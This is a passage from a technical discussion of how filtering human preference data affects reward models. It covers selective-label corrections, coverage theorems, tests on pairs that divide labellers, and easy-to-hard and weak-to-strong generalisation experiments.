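A natural remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of pair that the filter thinned out. A well-studied problem from outside AI training helps show when this works. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) considers decisions about bail. We find out whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose them.

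*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the standard correction, inverse probability weighting, which weights each labelled case by 1 divided by the chance that a case like it receives a label. If a quarter of such cases have labels, each labelled case counts four times. The method assumes that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label, which statisticians call positivity or overlap. It also assumes that, among cases that look the same in the data, whether a case has a label is unrelated to what the label would be.

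Overlap fails when a type of case has no chance of being selected. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released murder defendants to reweight. Likewise, if labellers must always skip a topic, there are no labels on it to reweight. When the chance is small, reweighting is possible but noisy. In the earlier invented example, filtering left 30 of 600 hard medication pairs, so each would need a weight of 20, and a single wrong label would count 20 times.

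Zhao proves that this limit applies to every learning method. If some cases appear in use but never in training, and nothing is assumed about the right answers there, two labelling rules can agree on every training case and give opposite answers on the missing ones. Both rules produce the same training data, so any method will learn the same model from both, and that model must do badly on the missing cases under at least one of the rules. Only an assumption that links the missing cases to the training cases can avoid this. One such assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the fluency example shows that this may not be enough.

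The other assumption fails when developers select on votes. A pair with a 60% preference for response A passes a filter requiring three unanimous votes 28% of the time, so inverse probability weighting would give it a weight of about 3.6. But 77% of the surviving labels on such pairs favour A, and weighting them all equally doesn't change that proportion. Reweighting can therefore restore the mix of pairs but not the missing disagreement. To recover the true margins, a developer needs the discarded votes or a model of why they are missing.

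De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the problem using calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and outcomes are available only for those. On the real data, a model trained on the investigated calls also gave low risk scores to the calls that staff were confident about dismissing, so it seems to have extrapolated reasonably well. When the researchers altered the data to separate investigated and dismissed calls more sharply, the model did badly on the dismissed calls, and the failure showed up only in a test set that included them.

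Their remedy was to find calls that staff almost always dismissed and use that decision as the missing label. This was possible because the hotline lacked outcomes for cases in which the experts were sure, and so agreed. The remedy doesn't transfer to confident-only preference data, because the missing cases are the ones in which people were unsure, so there is no consensus to use as a label.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision-makers to evaluate predictions. A similar method might work for preference data if some labellers skip far fewer pairs than others, since the labels from those who skip less could be used to test a reward model on pairs that their colleagues skip. The model still could not be tested this way on pairs that everyone skips.

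### Low error, high regret

Because of these gaps, a reward model can have a very low error on its data and still lead to high regret (lost true reward). Suppose only accuracy matters, so the true weights are (0, 2), but training has produced (1, 1). On new pairs of the kind the developer kept, the reward model matches labellers' choices 88% of the time, and no model could do better. On the hard pair, it always picks the more fluent response, which loses 2 units of true reward. If one prompt in ten offers a choice like this, the average regret is 0.2, however much training data there is.

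A test set that has been through the same filter won't show the loss, as with the validation pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) argues that selective labels have this problem in general, since the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

Regret can persist even when the data contain some relevant comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n greater than one. On the same problem, a more cautious method marks down responses that the data cover poorly, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result shows that the failure is possible but doesn't establish that it is common. The cautious method also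 needs good coverage of the best response, so it can't help when the data contain nothing like that response.

Other theorems quantify how much coverage is enough. Song and colleagues study reinforcement learning against a reward model whose mean squared error is ε on responses from the starting language model. They prove that the shortfall from the best possible result is at most a constant times C√ε, where the coverage number C limits how many times more probable training can make any response. Ignoring the constant, the bound for ε = 0.01 is 0.5 if C is 5 and 10 if C is 100. The bound therefore allows a large shortfall despite a small error on the data if training can move the language model towards responses that are rare there.

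In this theorem, C only has to cover language models whose distance from the starting one, measured by KL divergence, is at most 2R/β. Here R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. If filtering on unanimous votes triples R from 3 to 9, with β at 0.5, this limit rises from 12 to 36. C can grow exponentially with the distance, so inflated margins weaken the guarantee. A reward model trained on unanimous votes may therefore push the language model harder towards responses where the reward model's scores are least reliable, a problem known as overoptimisation.

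Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs broader coverage because its drift penalty applies only to responses in the data. Their example has three possible responses, one of which the starting model never produces. DPO can fit the other two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third. The overall result is then infinitely bad because it includes an infinite drift penalty for producing a response that used to be impossible, regardless of how bad the response is. Real language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so the practical damage would be finite.

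More labels can partly make up for poor coverage, but it may take a great many. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define a coverage number, C, by comparing how much the features vary in the data with how much they vary under the ideal language model. C is large when the data hardly vary in some direction that matters. They prove that, for any method restricted to a fixed dataset, the number of pairs needed in the worst case to reach an error of ε grows like C/ε². If the data don't vary at all in a direction that matters, C is infinite and no number of pairs is enough.

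In theory, collecting new labels during training greatly reduces the number needed. Kim and colleagues show that if people label responses from the latest version of the language model in every round, the number of labels DPO needs grows only like C × log(1/ε). With ε at 0.01 and constants ignored, that is about 5C labels instead of 10,000C. Fewer labels are needed because each round produces responses closer to the ideal, which makes the next labels more informative. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

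These results assume that prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution, so the coverage numbers describe missing responses, not missing topics. If a developer has excluded all medical prompts, the theorems don't apply to medical questions. Kim and colleagues also assume that new labels follow people's true preferences exactly. That may be a fair approximation for near ties, which labellers can judge if asked, but it is a poor one for cases beyond their competence, where each new round of labels could repeat the same mistake.

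### What pretraining may add

The fluency example treats all weights that fit the data as equally likely, but in practice the starting weights determine which of them training reaches. Each update changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features between the two responses. In the example, that difference is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so both weights change by the same amount and the gap between them stays fixed. The preference data determine only their sum. If training starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), and if it starts at (−1, 1), it ends at (0, 2).

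A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and the reward it learns also depends on how that model represents qualities such as accuracy. Suppose that a unit of accuracy changes the model's internal features three times as much as a unit of fluency. Starting from zero, training then reaches a margin of 2 with an effective weight of 0.2 on fluency and 1.8 on accuracy. On the hard pair, the fluent but less accurate response gets a margin of −1.4, so the model predicts that only 20% will prefer it. If the preference data stay the same but fluency has the threefold larger effect, the effective weights are reversed, the margin is +3.4, and the prediction is 97%.

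Pretraining thus acts like a prior over the weights. A language model that represents truth clearly could extrapolate well from easy labels to hard cases, while one in which polish is more prominent could extrapolate badly. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes fixed features and developers often retrain the whole network. It still shows why the size of the preference dataset and the model's fit to it are not enough to determine how well the model will extrapolate.

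Zhao argues that broad pretraining data make fewer cases truly unfamiliar to a model, since the data probably include similar language, code or reasoning. But Zhao adds that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to tell which cases it covers, and a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data. No experiment supports this argument. To learn how much weight a particular reward model gives to each quality, a developer has to test it on pairs in which qualities that usually occur together do not.

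## Testing the reward model on pairs that divide people

People tend to disagree on pairs in which two good qualities conflict, and an average score over a whole test set doesn't show how the reward model treats those pairs. To measure this, a developer has to collect several votes on each test pair and report results separately for pairs with high and low agreement.

### Running the test

1. Draw a random sample of pairs before applying any filter. Use prompts like those that users send, and responses from the language model that the reward model will score.
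2. Ask about ten labellers to judge each pair independently. Let them record ties and say how strong their preference is.
3. Pick half of each pair's votes at random and use them only to sort the pairs by agreement, for example into five-to-nil, four-to-one and three-to-two splits.
4. Use the other half to score the reward model in each group. Report its accuracy (the share of these votes that go to the response it scores higher), the average size of its margins, and its calibration, which is how closely its predicted vote shares match the actual ones.
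5. Use the strength ratings to separate the low-agreement pairs into near ties and divided pairs.

The votes used to sort the test pairs have to be different from the votes used to score the reward model, because selecting pairs by their votes makes preferences look clearer than they are, in test sets as well as in training data. If a developer picked test pairs on which three labellers agreed and then scored the reward model against those same three votes, a model whose margins were three times as large as they should be would look perfectly calibrated.

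Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, all pairs in a group have the same margin.

| Sorting votes | Pairs | Margin | Predicted share for the reward model's choice | Actual share for the reward model's choice | Actual share for the sorting votes' winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 360 | 1.8 | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| 4–1 | 340 | 1.7 | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| 3–2 | 300 | 1.5 | 82% | 55% | 58% |
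| All | 1,000 | 1.7 | 84% | 69% | 74% |

The last column shows how well a panel of five people predicts the votes of five others. Compared with that benchmark, the reward model's accuracy is respectable in every group, even where it is only 55%. But the developer should worry that the model predicts an 82% preference on pairs that split people almost evenly.

Halving every margin would bring the average prediction down to 70%, close to the actual 69%. But the three groups' predictions would be 71%, 70% and 68%, which is 9 points too low for the first group and 13 points too high for the last. Rescaling can correct uniform inflation, but the reward model's margins would still not distinguish the pairs that divide people from the rest.

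Some error of this kind is normal, since the votes used to sort the pairs contain information that the reward model doesn't have. Measuring how much the margins shrink from one group to the next is therefore more useful than expecting perfect calibration in each.

### Why accuracy means little near an even split

Many tests score a reward model against a single label per pair, often the majority vote. If 55% of people prefer response A, a majority of five randomly chosen labellers will prefer A only 59% of the time. On pairs like this, a reward model that always picks the more popular response scores 59%, and one that always picks the less popular response scores 41%. If people split exactly evenly, every reward model scores 50% on average.

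The same problem affects checks on labellers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that if people split 50/50 on a question, a labeller's answer can't show whether they thought carefully or clicked at random.

Accuracy also counts a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 3 equally, although their effects in reinforcement learning are very different.

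Even where preferences are clearer, a reward model's accuracy should be judged against how often people agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so 65% accuracy would be good for a reward model on the hard pairs but poor on the easy ones.

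### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues' figures of 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2 exclude pairs with only slight preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes them and finds votes on both sides in 46% of MultiPref pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Their estimates of how often each cause occurs, shown below, add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

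| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
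| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These figures are rough, because when three members of the team independently labelled the causes for 50 more pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why disagreements over refusals are so much more common there.

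Disagreement in the summary dataset seems to have a different mix of causes. According to Gooding and Mansoor, agreement among its researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some may have given way to their colleagues, but people are unlikely to talk each other out of a real difference in taste that often. People can check a summary against its source text, so more of the disagreement may come from details that one person noticed and another missed. A developer can't assume that the causes of disagreement in chat data apply to other tasks.

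### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

One of the HelpSteer2 models predicts a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 for each response. When labellers agreed on the better response, its ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. When most labellers saw a tie, the difference was 0.86. For divided pairs it was 1.22, and for those on which labellers held strong, opposite preferences it was 1.34, about 85% of the difference for agreed pairs.

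The team compared all the models by checking whether small margins could identify the most divided pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The eight ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, with Nemotron lowest and Skywork highest. If anything, their margins were slightly larger on divided pairs. The same models matched between 64% and 68% of individual votes, and a developer could not detect the problem from those accuracy figures.

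The results were little better for ties. On pairs that most labellers called a tie, Skywork predicted on average that 76% of people would prefer the response it scored higher, compared with 84% on pairs where labellers agreed on a winner.

Training on every vote instead of the majority label made the models less confident but no better at identifying pairs that divide people. On MultiPref, the average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties, as expected, because majority labels inflate margins. The AUROC also fell, from 0.46 to 0.44. On HelpSteer2, predictions for agreed pairs fell only from 75% to 72%, and the AUROC hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a spread of scores, which a later section covers.

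A result from Liu and colleagues seems at first to conflict with this. They tested the same Skywork model on six datasets of human preferences and sorted the pairs by how certain it was. On most of the datasets, when they looked at the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, it matched the human label over 90% of the time. People can't have been evenly divided on those pairs, or no model could have predicted the labels so well.

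Possibly only very large margins are informative. Alternatively, disputed pairs may have been removed from some of the datasets before release, or some datasets may have overlapped with Skywork's training data. Sorting pairs by the reward model's certainty, unlike sorting them by people's agreement, shows how far to trust a large margin on that dataset. A model can do well on this test and still give large margins to many divided pairs elsewhere.

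### Which side the model takes

Developers also use general language models as judges, asking them to name the better response or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges often name a winner even when labellers are divided. With a prompt from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, the judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs, 73% of its agreed pairs and 43% of the pairs that most labellers called ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57% of divided pairs, 65% of agreed pairs and 52% of ties.

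The judge also consistently favoured certain kinds of response. When labellers disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, it favoured those that recommended professional help over those that only said they couldn't comply. For vague prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant.

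These leanings affect benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, which uses a language model to judge answers to real users' prompts, for the prompts most likely to divide people. Twenty-one of the top 50 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

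For pairs that people disagree about, a test should record which response the reward model prefers, broken down by length, format and refusal. Even small margins matter if they nearly always favour the same kind of response, because their effect accumulates over many prompts during reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks that use language models as judges. That seems reasonable for ranking chatbots by ability. But if developers will use a reward model on divisive prompts, removing them from its test would be a mistake, because it would repeat the filtering of the training data that made the test necessary.

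### Questions with several right answers

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests near ties without any votes. The benchmark's developers wrote its 102 prompts with help from AI models. Each has several valid answers, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. To pass, a reward model must score right answers above wrong ones by more than its scores for the right answers differ from each other.

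In *RewardBench 2*, a high overall score doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model judge, had the best Ties score, 90.6, and scored 80.5 overall. Another Skywork model, based on Qwen3-4B, scored 75.5 overall and only 67.4 on Ties. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

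Training data sometimes made a large difference. The benchmark's developers trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs: Tulu, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork, with 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on Tulu, 56.0 after Skywork and 87.6 after both. One based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4. Combining the collections raised the score for every starting model they compared, although each score comes from the best of several training runs. They did not vary how strictly the data were filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much dropping ties from the training data lowers the score.

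More recent papers provide few comparable Ties scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves these prompts out because they don't fit its evaluation method. *VERA* (2026) includes them but has its judges select answers and ignores the score margins, so its figures aren't comparable with the published ones. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares reward models by their overall RewardBench 2 scores, in which Ties counts for a sixth.

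One reason for the neglect may be that Ties scores predict little about standard benchmarks. Across 113 reward models, the overall RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-N selection on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The correlation was lower for Ties because, according to the benchmark's developers, none of those tasks draws on the skill it tests. In best-of-N selection, it usually doesn't matter which of several valid answers scores highest, but it does matter in reinforcement learning.

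The test can't detect uniform inflation because it compares margins only with one another, so tripling all of a reward model's scores wouldn't change the result. It also uses questions whose valid answers are obviously equivalent, so a reward model could learn to treat "red" and "green" alike and still give a large margin to one side of a dispute over refusals. Passing the test is a useful minimum, but testing a reward model on divided pairs still requires the votes.

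### Training on agreed cases and testing on the rest

Researchers studied similar questions in classifiers before reward models became common. Leonardelli and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, grouped tweets by how much labellers agreed on whether they were offensive, then trained and tested classifiers on different groups. The choice of group strongly affected performance, and tweets with low agreement were much harder to classify. The researchers argued that disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was poor, and that test sets in particular should contain more ambiguous cases.

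In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted training examples by how a model's confidence in the correct label changed during training. Ambiguous examples, on which confidence varied a lot, contributed most to performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Easy examples were still needed for training to work well, and many of the hardest ones seemed to be mislabeled. This suggests training on a mix of easy and ambiguous examples, though a model's confidence is not the same as agreement between people.

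Gooding and Mansoor ran the closest equivalent experiment for reward models. From the summary dataset, they took pairs that more than one person had voted on and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons.

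The spread set gave the highest accuracy and improved fastest during training. The low-agreement set did clearly worse than the others, unsurprisingly, since a label on an evenly split pair is close to random.

They then checked whether the reward models' scores ranked summaries of news articles in the same order as expert ratings did. The table shows Kendall correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

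| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The spread set did better than the high-agreement set on coherence and relevance, which Gooding and Mansoor describe as hard to measure and a common source of disagreement between experts and non-experts. But it did far worse on factual consistency (whether the summary matches its source). They warn that reward models trained on high agreement may learn superficial features of quality, and they contrast grammar, which is easy to label, with factual correctness, which needs careful human judgement. The high-agreement set's much better result on factual consistency doesn't fit that explanation.

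They also used each reward model to train a small summarising model and measured its output with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. The spread set again gave the best results, at least until the summariser began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. With the high-agreement set, two of the three ROUGE measures didn't improve. ROUGE is a weak guide, though, since its correlations with the expert ratings were between 0.07 and 0.59.

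This is some evidence against keeping only agreed pairs, but it comes from one task and small training sets, with one reward model for each set. Gooding and Mansoor also acknowledge that the random and spread sets had similar mixes of agreement. Yet the two sets' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If sets this similar can differ by 0.34, the difference of 0.40 between the spread and high-agreement sets may have little to do with agreement.

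For a developer deciding whether to filter, the random set is the more relevant comparison because it represents the unfiltered data. It beat the high-agreement set on three of the four qualities and nearly matched it on factual consistency. Its average correlation was 0.63, against 0.57 for both the high-agreement and spread sets. Gooding and Mansoor report test accuracy only across all pairs, so it isn't clear whether the more varied training sets helped on the close pairs, the clear ones or both.

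## Testing a reward model on problems harder than its training data

Collecting more votes can show how a reward model treats pairs that labellers disagree on, but it doesn't help with cases beyond the labellers' competence, where most of the votes may be wrong. To test how the model handles such cases, a developer can take problems with known answers, train the model on the easy ones, and use the answers to the hard ones only to check the result. Doing well on the hard problems after this training is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

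### Running the test

1. Choose a field where the right answers don't depend on the labellers' opinions, such as mathematics, programming or medical exams.
2. Sort the problems into several levels by how hard they are for the people who would label them. One way is to give some of those people the problems without the answers and count their mistakes.
3. For each problem, collect correct and incorrect responses from the language model that the reward model will score, and pair them up.
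4. Train a reward model on the easy pairs only, using the same labellers and the same confidence filter as for the real training data.
5. Train another reward model, from the same starting model, on the same number of correctly labelled hard pairs.
6. Test both on new hard pairs, along with a baseline that has had neither kind of training.

The layperson-and-expert experiment that Bowkis and colleagues suggest is a version of this test.

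Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, summarise the result as the share of the gap recovered:

share recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

Each term is a score on the hard test problems. A share of 100% means that training on easy problems worked as well as training on hard ones, 0% means that it didn't improve the score, and a negative share means that it lowered the score.

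In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, for example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems from one of five difficulty levels at a time. Unlike a reward model, it solves problems instead of judging solutions, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows the model's accuracy on level 5, the hardest.

| Level of training problems | Accuracy on level 5 | Share recovered |
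|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 100% |

For level 1, the calculation is (32.5 − 22.5) / (47.5 − 22.5) = 10/25, or 40%.

The shares are less precise than they look, because there seem to be only 40 test problems per level (the scores are all multiples of 2.5%). On a different and apparently larger set of level-5 problems, the same untrained model scored 43.5%, so the 22.5% in the table may be low by chance. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on level 5 untrained and 52.5% after training on level 5, a gap of only one problem. Training it on level 2 instead gave 47.5%, one problem below the untrained score, which works out as a share of −100%. A developer should check that the gap is large compared with the sampling error before dividing by it.

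The result also depends on the baseline. A new reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, so without training it picks the right response about half the time. Suppose the easy-trained reward model is right on 74% of hard pairs and the hard-trained one on 80%. Measured from 50%, easy training recovers 24/30 of the gain from hard training, or 80%. But if the starting language model already gets 70% when asked which response is better, the share is 4/10, or 40%. The lower figure better measures how much the easy labels added.

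### Easy questions and their answers

Hase and colleagues obtained the most hopeful results. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open language model from 2023. In their main experiments, they put eight or ten example questions with answers into the model's prompt and then asked it hard questions. They compared how well it did with easy examples, hard examples and no examples.

| Test | Easy examples | Hard questions | Share recovered | 95% interval |
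|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| Science and mathematics exams | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
| Mathematics word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |
| General-knowledge questions | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 points |

Only the school science result is precise. The other intervals are wide, partly because there was little accuracy to recover. On the exam questions as a whole, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 48% to 57%, so an error of a few points in any of the three scores changes the share recovered by a lot. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 160 examples instead, the share stayed between 70% and 100% on three of the four tests but was lower on the word problems.

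They attribute this to knowledge the model had already learned during pretraining, which the examples only prompted it to use. Showing the model the format of the questions doesn't seem to be enough. When they tried trivially simple questions in the same format, performance still varied with the difficulty of the examples. They could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

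Easy labels also have practical advantages. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and compared training sets of equal cost. More often than not, the easy set gave better results on hard questions. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On the exam questions, easy data did better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such rates are realistic, given the estimates they cite that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on one broad exam benchmark and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

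This supports leaving out hard cases that the available labellers often get wrong, at least when the starting model already knows a lot about the subject. It is less clear that the result applies to reward models. One of Hase and colleagues' methods trains only a scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. This is very close to reward modelling, and with two answers the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. But the consistently high shares they report are for prompting and fine-tuning, not for this method.

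### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) directly tested reward models on MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. They trained the reward models on labels of correctness instead of preferences. Some were process reward models, which judge each step of a solution, others predicted whether the whole solution was right, and the best ones did both.

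The team used these reward models to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting gives each solution a vote in proportion to its reward-model score. With reward models trained only on levels 1–3, weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, with a larger advantage on harder problems. It also beat best-of-N selection, which picks the single highest-scoring solution. The researchers suspect that best-of-N selection exploits the reward model's mistakes. The reward models generalised best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

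In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The reward model provided the only feedback on hard problems. On easy problems, they also checked the model's final answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, checking final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All problems, checking final answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
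| All problems, with the easy-trained reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The reward model helped, but mostly on easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test set had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. After training with the reward model, the model solved 48 more problems, of which 41 were easy and seven were hard. When the team repeated the experiment with different training data, accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more problems.

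The share of the gap recovered makes no sense here because the gap is negative. Training with the correct answers to all the problems left the model worse on hard ones than before. Sun, Yu and colleagues chose not to calculate such a share because easy-only training sometimes did better than training on everything. Checking final answers is also not the same as using a reward model trained on hard labels. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on easy problems can be useful on somewhat harder ones, but it can't show how much better a reward model trained on hard problems would have been.

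Their programming results are more informative about judging. They trained a reward model on introductory problems and had it choose one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. On 300 harder, interview-style problems, 10.7% of its choices passed all the tests. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 18.3%. The reward model therefore achieved roughly 40% of the possible gain, about the same as on introductory problems (44%). It was mediocre on both, but doesn't seem to have been much worse on the harder problems. The test also included 100 competition problems, but the language model solved only eight of those in 16 attempts, too few to show how well the reward model judged them.

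### Reward models trained on preferences

The evidence from preference data is weaker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a person supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers measured the share recovered in a similar way, but used the small model's score as the baseline and the large model's score when trained on correct labels as the ceiling.

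On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling with the preference data used for ChatGPT, the share recovered was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. For example, if the small reward model were right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling were 70%, a large model trained on the small one's labels would typically reach about 61%.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent the difference between preferred and rejected responses very clearly. When they first trained the large model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without any ratings, the share of the performance gap it recovered rose by roughly 10–20%. Using models of intermediate size as a chain of supervisors helped with chess puzzles but made no difference to reward modelling.

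This experiment is closer to keeping hard cases with unreliable labels than to leaving them out. A large model can learn to copy the mistakes in a small model's labels, and reliable easy labels contain fewer mistakes. So the 10% figure doesn't estimate how well training only on confident labels would work, but it does make it risky to assume that the high shares on factual questions also apply to preferences.

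*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can do well on test pairs from the same dataset but fail on other preference datasets. It presents evidence that training can make the model rely more on features of the original dataset and less on general ones. Developers testing a preference reward model should therefore vary the source of the pairs as well as their difficulty.

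*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a process reward model trained to judge the steps of artificial symbolic reasoning problems, then tested on mathematical solutions. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, which is still poor.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares a judge's scores with an answer key as the reward for training another model. On the full set of MATH training problems, the judge's scores worked as well as the key. The researchers then trained on only the 1,758 problems that the model solved at most three times in eight attempts. At every difficulty level, the model trained with the judge's scores still did better than the untrained model, but the model trained with the answer key did better still at levels 2, 4 and 5.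 A reward that seems as good as an answer key on a broad mix of problems can therefore be worse on hard ones. The comparison doesn't directly measure easy-to-hard generalisation, because it varies the reward and not the difficulty of the judge's training data.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge the hopeful results. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions, rather than training reward models, and used a much finer scale of difficulty than the earlier experiments.

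They took six datasets of questions on science, mathematics and reasoning, and collected the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each from a public leaderboard. They then estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = sigmoid(model's ability − question's difficulty)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model and a question in place of the two responses. A question is hard if even capable models tend to get it wrong. The researchers divided each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

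The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank with distance, and performance sometimes fell below the untrained baseline. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but performance quickly got worse from about the middle of the scale. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks it made the model worse at the easy questions.

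Some of these failures may have little to do with difficulty. On the school science dataset, fine-tuning hardly improved results even on neighbouring groups, so there was almost no gain to carry over. Four of the six datasets had only about 75 to 130 questions per group. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, which can leave less room for improvement. When the researchers first fine-tuned on MATH's own answers and solutions, every model became worse than it was before fine-tuning. They avoided this by using correct solutions written by language models. The experiment also has no ceiling like the one in Hase and colleagues' formula, because the researchers left out results from training and testing on the same group.

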